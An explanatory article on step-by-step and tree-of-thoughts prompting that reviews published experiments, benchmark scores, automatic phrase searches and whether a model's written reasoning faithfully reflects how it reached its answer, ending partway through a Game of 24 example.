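# Step-by-step and tree-of-thoughts prompting: how they work, when they help, and whether the written reasoning is faithful

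## Direct answers, written reasoning and how they are compared

Step-by-step prompting and tree-of-thoughts prompting get a large language model to write out intermediate work before it answers. In step-by-step prompting, the user changes only the input, either by showing the model a few worked solutions or by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Tree-of-thoughts prompting uses a program that asks the model for several possible next steps, has the model rate them and drops the weak ones. Researchers introduced these methods in 2022 and 2023 and reported large gains on arithmetic and puzzles without retraining the models. Many newer models write steps unprompted, so it is unclear how much the prompting still adds. Whether the written steps actually explain the answer, as they appear to, is a separate question.

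### How a model produces text

A language model estimates how likely any piece of text is to follow another. It works in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text that the user supplies at the start is the prompt. The probability of a whole output is a product with one factor per token:

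P(t₁, …, tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Everything to the right of the bar is input. If the model has just written that 3 apples are left, those words are now part of the input, along with the question, and the model can use them to compute every later token.

Each run of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce one token, which limits the computation in that run. A model that answers immediately has to solve the whole problem within that limit, whereas writing out steps gives it another run for each token and stores its intermediate results in the text.

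Mistakes also become part of the input, and they stay there even if the model later corrects them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wrote that models of this kind "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" and that a solution soon becomes unrecoverable once it goes off course. That is too strong as a general claim, because a later sentence can retract an earlier one, and newer models often write corrections.

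Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes temperature as the balance between randomness and determinism. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. The first token is the most probable in every case, so greedy decoding always picks it.

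### One problem, answered both ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. The prompt puts a solved problem about tennis balls before the question. When the solved problem shows only its result, 11, the model copies that format and answers 27. This is a direct answer, because no written steps come before it. When the solved problem also shows its working (5 balls, plus 2 cans of 3, makes 11), the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer is 9. These intermediate steps are a chain of thought, and they put the 3 in the text before the model adds 6 to it.

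This is a few-shot prompt, meaning that it contains a few examples of the task. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses "zero-shot" for a prompt with no examples, only the question and perhaps a fixed phrase around it.

If x is the question, z a chain of thought and y the final answer, then the chance that a step-writing model ends on y is a sum over every chain it might have written:

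P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Greedy decoding generates a single chain and returns its answer. Self-consistency samples several chains and returns the most frequent answer, which is a rough estimate of the y with the largest sum.

### The first experiments with worked examples

The idea that models do better when they write out steps is older than prompting them to do so. Cobbe and colleagues took a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained it further on written solutions to school mathematics problems. It solved 20.6% of the test, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to output only the final answer. Wei and colleagues later got models to write steps without further training, and their paper introduced few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

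The step-by-step prompt placed eight example problems, with solutions written out by hand, before each test question. The baseline prompt gave examples as questions and answers only. The same eight worked solutions were used for every arithmetic test except a multiple-choice one. The experiments covered five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, in sizes from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters. All the models used greedy decoding.

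Two of the tests recur throughout later papers. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, has 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MultiArith, from Roy and Roth's *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (2016), has 600 easier multi-step problems, with 100 for each of six combinations of operations, such as addition followed by subtraction.

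The percentages of problems solved, as Wei and colleagues report them, were as follows:

| Model and parameters | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | MultiArith, direct | MultiArith, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 91.7 |

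In the headline result, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% with direct answers to 56.9% with written reasoning. It reached 58.6% when an external calculator redid the arithmetic in the model's equations. (Kojima and colleagues give 58.1% for the result without the calculator in their introduction, but their table gives 56.9%.) The previous best was 55%, from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on the GSM8K training problems and paired with a second model that picked the best of many sampled solutions. PaLM matched that with eight examples and one attempt per question, although it was three times the size.

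Wei and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters, and that smaller models write fluent but illogical steps. Their results only partly support this. The smallest models did get worse on GSM8K, but PaLM 62B's score tripled there and rose tenfold on MultiArith. It is safer to conclude that the benefit grows with model size and appears in smaller models when the multi-step problems are easier. On problems that need a single operation, writing out steps did not help PaLM 540B, which solved 94.1% of them either way.

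They also tested which features of the written steps improve accuracy, using LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with chains of thought. Asking for only an equation before the answer gave 5.4%. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, no better than leaving it out. This is expected, because the model generates text one token at a time, so text after the answer cannot affect it. Another variant replaced the steps with a row of dots to test whether extra computation alone would help. It scored 6.4%, but I would not rely on that result.

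The row was only as long as the problem's equation, far shorter than a written solution, so it allowed little extra computation.

The wording of the examples generally had a modest effect. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with those. The exception was a toy task about tracking coin flips, where accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written the examples, compared with about 50% for direct answers. All these comparisons count only whether the final answer is right and don't adjust for length, though a chain of thought can take dozens of tokens where a direct answer takes a handful.

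### Models that write steps unprompted

GPT-3 and PaLM could write out a solution, but only if the prompt called for one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without examples or a special phrase in the prompt. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts its parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable.

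Testing GPT-3 with and without "Let's think step by step" compares written steps with a direct answer. A reasoning model writes steps either way, so the same test compares one set of written steps with another, unless the experimenter can switch off the built-in reasoning.

Training that rewards only the final answer also leaves the steps unchecked. Similarly, Cobbe and colleagues labelled sampled solutions by their final number alone, and noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

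### Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility

Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They read 50 LaMDA solutions to GSM8K problems that had the right final answer, and found sound steps in all but two according to the main text, or all but one according to the appendix. One exception concerns 36 penguins, of which a third go for a swim and another third go into a cave. The model works out that 12 are swimming and 12 are in the cave, and then states that 12 are left, without doing the subtraction. Wei and colleagues expected more correct answers from faulty reasoning on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, where a wrong path can easily lead to the right option.

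That exercise measured whether the steps were correct, which is different from whether they were faithful. Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Camburu, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a valid argument for the right answer.

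A model's written steps can be correct even if it didn't use them to reach its answer. For example, a model might have seen the apple problem many times in training and simply recall that the answer is 9. It would still write 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 if its prompt asked for steps. Those steps are correct and would convince a reader, but they had no part in producing the answer.

An output from PaLM 62B may illustrate the opposite case. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, but the right answer is 8. If the written multiplication really produced the 24, the reasoning is faithful, even though it is wrong and a careful reader would reject it.

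The written text doesn't distinguish these cases from their opposites. Because the model generates text token by token, the written steps are available to it when it produces the answer, but it may not use them. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, because people judge plausibility instead. They also reject scoring explanations against the correct answer, because a good method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation than with none.

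They were writing about explanation methods in general, before chain-of-thought prompting. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Their reason was that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so there will always be some input where the two differ. On that view, the same model's chain of thought could reflect its work well on a long multiplication but poorly on a question it can answer from memory.

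## Experiments with an added phrase

Worked examples take effort to write, and examples written for one kind of problem can work badly for another. Kojima and colleagues replaced them with a trigger phrase, a short fixed sentence that makes the model write steps. They used "Let's think step by step" for every task. They ran most of their experiments in April and May 2022 on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Newer models have since replaced it and the other models that researchers tested with such phrases between 2022 and 2024, so the scores are now of historical interest.

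### One question, two prompts

The method runs the model twice on each question. The first prompt gives the question after "Q:", then "A:" and the trigger phrase, and the model continues from there. In one MultiArith problem, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of chocolates with 6 pieces in each and gives 5 boxes to his brother. The model wrote that he had 84 pieces, gave away 30 and had 54 left.

The second prompt repeats all of that text and adds the start of a sentence for the model to finish. When the answer is a number, the added words are "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and here the model completed them with 54. For a question with five options they are "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". If x is the question, t the trigger phrase, a the answer phrase and G(…) the text that greedy decoding adds to its input, then the chain of thought z and the answer y are:

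z = G(x, t)

y = G(x, t, z, a)

The direct-answer baseline skips the first line. The model receives the question and the answer phrase, without the "Therefore", and generates the answer immediately: y = G(x, a).

A small program then extracts the answer from the completion. It takes the first number, the first capital letter, or the first "yes" or "no", so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. This rule can give the model credit when it hasn't settled on one answer. On one CommonsenseQA question, the model ended by naming all five options, A to E, and the program took A, which was correct. Few-shot prompts don't need the second run, because every example ends with "The answer is" and the model copies the format.

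Output length also mattered. Kojima and colleagues limited output to 128 tokens for every model except PaLM, which had a limit of 256. On a problem about selling chocolate bars, the model reached the limit while setting up an equation, then completed the answer phrase with $12 instead of $18.

### Results on 12 datasets

The tests covered 12 datasets. Six contain arithmetic word problems. SingleEq and AddSub are the easiest of these, and AQUA-RAT consists of multiple-choice algebra problems. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA test everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA's questions are all yes-or-no. In Date Understanding the model works out a date from a description, and in Shuffled Objects it follows three objects as they change places. In Last Letters it joins the last letters of four names. In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, four people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model decides whether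 it is still heads up.

Kojima and colleagues also repeated the runs with the answer phrase "The answer is", which did not specify a format. The table gives text-davinci-002's accuracy in percent with both wordings.

| Dataset | Direct, format specified | With trigger phrase, format specified | Direct, plain wording | With trigger phrase, plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
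| AddSub | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| AQUA-RAT | 22.4 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |
| Shuffled Objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| Last Letters | 0.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
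| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |

The best-known gains are on MultiArith, where accuracy rose by 61 points to 78.7%, and on GSM8K, where it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Both gains remain with the plain wording. The phrase made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub, whose problems don't need several steps of calculation, and it lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 64.6%.

StrategyQA shows how misleading a weak baseline can be. The phrase appears to add 42 points with the specified format, but it lowers the score by 2 points with the plain wording. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so ignorance alone can't explain a direct score of 12.7%. Most likely the model often completed "The answer (Yes or No) is" with text that contained neither word, and the program marked it wrong. Kojima and colleagues did not count StrategyQA as a success, and wrote that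 the phrase gave no gains on commonsense tasks. Coin Flip's baseline has the same defect, but the phrase still adds 34 points on that task with the plain wording.

Some of the drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA came from reasonable chains of thought that led to the wrong option. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room and that the room would be in a house, so it answered "house". The expected answer was "child's room".

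Google's PaLM 540B improved similarly, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. On SVAMP, it scored 63.1% with or without the phrase.

### The phrase compared with worked examples

Text-davinci-002 still scored higher with eight worked examples than with the phrase, reaching 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. With the phrase, it scored more than twice as high as with eight examples without steps. Adding the phrase to the start of each worked solution raised the GSM8K score to 51.5% but left the MultiArith score almost unchanged at 92.8%.

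The phrase's advantage is that it doesn't have to be tailored to each task. When Kojima and colleagues put worked CommonsenseQA examples in front of MultiArith problems, accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 78.7% with the phrase. The same examples raised accuracy on AQUA-RAT to 31.9%, from 22.4% for direct answers. CommonsenseQA and AQUA-RAT are both multiple-choice, so the model may have picked up the format from the examples more than the method.

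The two prompts also produced different mistakes. With the phrase, the model sometimes reached the right number and kept calculating. In one problem, Adam buys 13 fairground tickets at $9 each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly found that the ride cost $81, then subtracted that from the $117 he had spent on all the tickets and answered $36. Unnecessary steps like this accounted for 10% of the wrong answers sampled with the phrase and 2.4% of those with worked examples, which show the model where to stop.

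### Small models

Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models, from about 300 million parameters to 540 billion. They tested 15 of them on MultiArith, where 11 scored below 4% with the phrase and below 5% without it. The largest of the 11 with a published size, the 13-billion-parameter OPT, fell from 3.7% to 2.2% with the phrase. PaLM's two smaller versions gained little on GSM8K, with the 8-billion-parameter model rising from 2.1% to 2.4% and the 62-billion one from 7.0% to 10.5%. Wei and colleagues had tripled the 62-billion model's score to 29.9% with worked examples, so a mid-sized model could use steps that the phrase alone did not prompt it to write.

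The phrase's effect seemed to depend on instruction training as well as size. With the phrase, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no instruction training, rose only from 3.3% to 19.0% on MultiArith. OpenAI's first large instruction-trained version, text-davinci-001, rose from 8.0% to 47.8%, and text-davinci-002 reached 78.7%. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the later two models. If they were similar in size to the original, as the shared name "davinci" suggests, instruction training made the phrase several times as effective.

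### Sixteen phrases

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002 to find out how much the wording mattered. They grouped the phrases into those that encourage reasoning, those that discourage or misdirect it, and those unrelated to it.

| Phrase | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7 |
| First, | instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5 |
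| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3 |
| Let's think | instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
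| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| (no phrase) | | 17.7 |

Every phrase that encourages reasoning beat the baseline by at least 28 points, and none of the others beat it by more than about one, so adding words to the prompt doesn't help by itself. Accuracy with the phrases that encourage reasoning ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%, and their literal meaning doesn't predict the order very well. "First," doesn't refer to thinking, yet it came within 1.4 points of the best phrase, or about 8 problems out of 600. "Let's think", which is part of the best phrase, scored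 21 points lower than the full phrase.

The winning phrase's exact lead is not very informative, because the phrases were compared on the same 600 problems used for the headline result. Choosing the best of several phrases this way tends to inflate its reported score. That could explain a point or two of the gain on MultiArith, but not a gain of 61 points.

### Automatic searches for a better phrase

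Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically, and other researchers soon used language models to search for them. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) presented one of the first such methods, Automatic Prompt Engineer, in which a model proposes instructions and a program scores them. The phrase it produced begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and then mentions being sure of the right answer. On text-davinci-002, this phrase scored 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, compared with 78.7% and 40.7% for the original phrase.

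Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, described a longer search called OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting. One model writes candidate phrases and another, the scorer, answers problems with them:

1. The writing model receives the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, worst first, along with three sample problems and a request for a phrase that scores higher.
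2. It writes eight new phrases, sampled at temperature 1 for variety.
3. The scorer tries each phrase on a fixed 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems, about 260 of them, using greedy decoding.
4. The program adds the new phrases and their scores to the list, and the loop repeats for up to 200 rounds.

With Google's PaLM 2-L as the scorer, the best phrase was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It solved 80.2% of the GSM8K test, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no phrase. The results don't support the conclusion that telling the model to calm down helps. A second search ended on "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%, or about four fewer problems out of 1,319. In the first search, "Let's do the math!" had already reached 78.2% on the training sample by round 6, about a hundred rounds before the "deep breath" phrase appeared.

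The reported gain is also somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose which phrase to report for each pair of models by its score on the same test. Small differences in the set-up matter as well. Wang and Zhou, also at Google, later measured 75.1% for "Let's think step by step" on what appears to be the same PaLM 2-L model and the same test. That is 3.3 points above Yang's figure, a larger difference than Automatic Prompt Engineer's gain on GSM8K.

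Slight changes in wording had large effects on PaLM 2-L's scores. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%. The second phrase roughly combines the first with the original phrase, but it scored lower than either.

### Whether the best phrase carries over

The winning phrases did not transfer reliably from one model to another. Automatic Prompt Engineer's phrase, which had beaten the original on text-davinci-002, scored only 58.8% on PaLM 2-L, 13 points below the original. On text-bison, a PaLM 2 model trained to follow instructions, it was slightly ahead, with 65.6% compared with 64.4%. Text-bison also had less to gain from a phrase, since it solved 56.8% of GSM8K problems without one. The best phrase that Yang and colleagues found for text-bison was "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", which scored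 68.5%. The phrase that GPT-4 wrote for text-bison did worse than the original.

*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reran the search on five other models. The phrase it found beat "Let's think step by step" on LLaMa-2-7b, by 29.8% to 24.3%, and on Gemini-Pro, by 76.9% to 71.3%, but did worse on Mistral 7B, LLaMa-2-13b and LLaMa-2-70b. The phrase listed for both LLaMa-2-7b and LLaMa-2-70b is "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection with arithmetic. It raised the 7b model's score by more than 5 points and lowered the 70b model's by more than 11. This kind of search can apparently settle on a phrase that helps one model but not others.

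*A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) reports early 2023 tests of ten prompts on six models, using 198 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, science and medicine. Agreement with the correct answers was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the models, direct prompting scored 0.49, the original phrase 0.51 and Automatic Prompt Engineer's phrase 0.53. GPT-4 gained the most, scoring 0.71, 0.80 and 0.83 respectively. On Google's Flan-T5-xxl, both phrases scored lower than direct prompting.

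Hebenstreit et al. concluded that the gains from reasoning prompts are robust across models and datasets, but their figures support a weaker claim. The 95% intervals for the three averages overlap heavily, running from 0.45 to 0.52 for direct prompting and from 0.47 to 0.55 for the original phrase. Overlap doesn't prove there was no difference, since every prompt was tested on the same questions, but a difference this small is hard to call robust. On text-davinci-002, the model that had gained 61 points on MultiArith, the original phrase raised alpha from 0.41 to 0.42. That fits the flat commonsense scores of 2022 and suggests that the kind of question matters more than the choice between two good phrases.

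### Asking for a plan

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) began by examining the mistakes that remained with "Let's think step by step". Given this phrase, text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002, got 46 of 100 GSM8K problems wrong. The researchers attributed 7 of these errors to faulty calculation, 12 to a missing step and 27 to misunderstanding the problem.

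The replacement phrase tells the model to understand the problem and "devise a plan", then carry out the plan step by step. A longer version, PS+, also tells it to extract relevant variables and their numbers, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to arithmetic and common sense. Average accuracy on six arithmetic datasets was 70.4% with the original phrase, 72.9% with the replacement and 76.7% with PS+. Prompting with worked examples averaged 77.6%. On GSM8K, the gain from PS+ was smaller, from 56.4% to 59.3%.

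On the same 100 problems, PS+ reduced the wrong answers to 39. Missing steps fell from 12 to 7 and calculation errors from 7 to 5, while misunderstandings stayed at 27. The phrase seems to have made the working more complete without improving the model's reading of the question. More instructions did not always help. A phrase that asked the model to extract variables but not to make a plan scored 50.5% on GSM8K, below the original.

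Wang and colleagues tried several versions of PS+ on each dataset and reported the best version's score as the main result for AQuA and GSM8K. Three versions that differ by a few words, such as "complete" before "plan", scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0% on AQuA. The test had only 254 questions, so the lowest and highest scores differ by eight answers.

Much of the advantage disappeared on the next model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Jin, Liu and Tan (2024) tested it on the same six arithmetic datasets in *Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Guided by Evolutionary Algorithms in Large Language Models*. The original phrase averaged 80.7%, the plan 79.5% and PS+ 81.2%, so the lead of PS+ over the original phrase shrank from 6.3 points to half a point. On Last Letters, PS+ had raised text-davinci-003's score from 64.8% to 75.2%, but it lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 72.6% to 70.4%. It kept a 6-point lead on CommonsenseQA.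 On GPT-4, the gains on three arithmetic datasets ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 points.

Jin and colleagues proposed choosing a phrase separately for each question. In their method, the model combines and alters two starting phrases, picks one of the results, and uses it to rewrite the question before solving it. Accuracy averaged 83.5% on the arithmetic datasets. Rewriting the question contributed to this accuracy, which fell on every dataset they checked when they left that step out. A much simpler addition, an instruction to read the question again, averaged 82.3%, which also beat PS+.

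Researchers were still using these wordings in 2025. The baseline prompts in *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) include the PS+ wording and end with "Please reason step by step". *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) tried substitutes such as "bit-by-bit" and "piecemeal".

### Whether the phrase adds an ability

A trigger phrase changes only the input, but it could still add an ability for the length of one answer by supplying a method that the model would not otherwise apply, as a worked example can. Alternatively, the model may already be able to produce step-by-step solutions but give them a low probability, which the phrase raises. In the notation for a chain of thought, the phrase t would then replace P(z | x) with P(z | x, t), shifting probability from immediate answers to chains the model could already produce.

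Neither "Let's think step by step" nor "First," contains any information about arithmetic, so they probably don't supply a method. Selection also explains why small models gained nothing, since they had few sound chains to select. If selection is the explanation, a model that writes steps anyway should not need "Let's think step by step". *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reports this for ChatGPT, where the phrase had no significant effect on tasks that already drew out a chain of thought.

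Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked more directly for reasoning chains that appear without any added phrase. They gave models only the question, followed by "A:". They then started an answer with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each greedily, which gave ten different outputs.

One GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. PaLM 2-L's greedy output immediately gave $60, which is wrong. The output that started from the tenth most probable first token began "We can calculate the price" and continued with a calculation that gave the right answer, $64. Most of the other outputs shown for this question also gave $60, so a majority vote would not have selected $64.

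They picked out the good output by the model's confidence in its answer. For an answer of n tokens, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token at each position, the measure is:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The greedy answer, $60, had a Δ of 0.029, while the answer that followed reasoning, $64, had a Δ of 0.994. Wang and Zhou checked the most confident of the ten outputs for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and found that 88% of these outputs contained a chain of thought.

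This method, called CoT-decoding, raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the full GSM8K test from 34.8% to 63.2% without an added phrase, examples or further training. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6%, because the model tended to answer immediately and the samples seldom began differently. On questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 57% to 95%, and the successful outputs stated the year before answering.

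These results show that the chains were already available without the phrase, at least for school arithmetic and simple facts, but the phrase may do more than select them. With one greedy output, "Let's think step by step" scored 75.1% on PaLM 2-L, so CoT-decoding recovered about 70% of the phrase's gain while generating ten times as many outputs. When both had ten outputs, the phrase with a majority vote scored 85.3%. The remaining difference could equally come from something the phrase adds or from limits of CoT-decoding, which branches only at the first token and can pick the wrong output. Combining the phrase with CoT-decoding gave 87.0%.

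CoT-decoding did worse on artificial puzzles that need several steps. It raised PaLM 2-L from 70% to 94% on coin problems with two possible flips, but only from 53% to 57% with three and from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that the model could produce correct chains for solutions of one or two steps but began to struggle at three, where it would start tracking the coin and then lose track of its state. They concluded that on familiar tasks prompts mostly bring out reasoning the model can already do, but that on these puzzles worked examples play a "teaching" role, for instance by showing it how to write down the state after every step.

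Their conclusion about teaching concerns worked examples and doesn't explain one of the 2022 results. On coin problems with four possible flips, adding the phrase alone raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 53.8% to 87.8% under the plain wording, although the phrase contains nothing about coins or tracking. The most likely source of this gain is the model's extra training on instructions. Wang and Zhou found that such training moves chains of thought up among the first few outputs, and this model's training may also have included step-by-step solutions to similar puzzles. OpenAI published too little about the training data for anyone outside the company to check.

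## How tree of thoughts works and what its first tests found

Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes a vote on their answers. This can outvote a mistake in one chain, but only after the model has finished every chain. Tree of thoughts, introduced in 2023, has the model judge partial solutions, so a program can drop a bad one before the model continues it.

### Voting over complete chains

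Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the eight worked solutions from the first chain-of-thought experiments but sampled 40 chains for each question instead of decoding one greedily. If m chains end on the answers y₁, …, yₘ, the method returns

ŷ = argmax over y of Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if chain i ended on y and 0 if it didn't, so the sum counts the votes for y. PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA.

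The vote helps when correct chains agree on an answer and wrong chains reach different ones. Suppose 40% of a model's chains reach the right answer and no more than 10% reach any one wrong answer. A single chain is wrong 60% of the time, but a vote over 40 chains is almost always right. If 45% of the chains instead reach the same wrong answer, sampling more chains makes the vote more likely to pick that answer.

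The team also tried weighting each vote by the average probability the model gave to the tokens in the chain behind it. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as a plain count, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

Self-consistency needs answers that can match exactly, so it can't choose between essays. It also doesn't branch within a chain. Each chain runs independently to its end, even if its first line has already made the right answer impossible, and a chain with a good first line gets only one attempt at the second line.

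### The four design choices

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds on an idea from the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Each node in the tree is a state, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], containing the question x and the thoughts written so far. A program stores the tree and sends the model a separate prompt whenever it needs new thoughts or a rating. Applying the method to a new kind of problem involves four choices.

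In tree of thoughts, a thought is the unit of text that serves as one step, and its size depends on the task. Yao and colleagues used one equation in an arithmetic game, one word in a crossword and a short plan in a writing task. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good and varied ones, but large enough for it to judge whether each one helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too long to write coherently in one go.

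Another choice is how to generate thoughts. The program can sample the same prompt several times or ask for a list of different thoughts in one output. Separate samples work well for paragraphs, which rarely come out the same twice. Single words or equations would often repeat across samples, so a list works better for them, because the model writes each new thought with the earlier ones in its context.

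The state evaluator rates how promising each partial solution is. In these experiments, it was the same model with a different prompt. It can try a few quick continuations of each state, then rate that state separately with a number or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". For example, a quick trial might show that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, or that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach it. The evaluator can instead compare several states and vote for the best, which suits qualities such as coherence that are hard to score in isolation. Repeating the ratings makes them more reliable but takes more computation.

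The last choice is the search algorithm. Depth-first search follows the most promising thought, then the most promising one after that, until it completes a solution or the rating falls below a threshold. It then returns to the previous state and tries the next thought there, which is called backtracking. Breadth-first search advances several states together:

1. Start with a list that contains only the question.
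2. Ask the model for up to k next thoughts for each state on the list, and add each thought to its state to make a new, longer state.
3. Have the state evaluator rate all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest ratings and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the states contain T thoughts.
6. Have the model write an answer from the highest-rated state.

The number b is the breadth of the search.

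### A worked Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Every solution takes three operations, so Yao and colleagues made each thought one equation and set the number of steps, T, to 3. They kept five states at each step and had GPT-4 rate every proposal three times, each time as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".

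For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the table shows some thoughts that the model could propose, the numbers that each leaves, and whether those numbers can still make 24.

| Step | Thought | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
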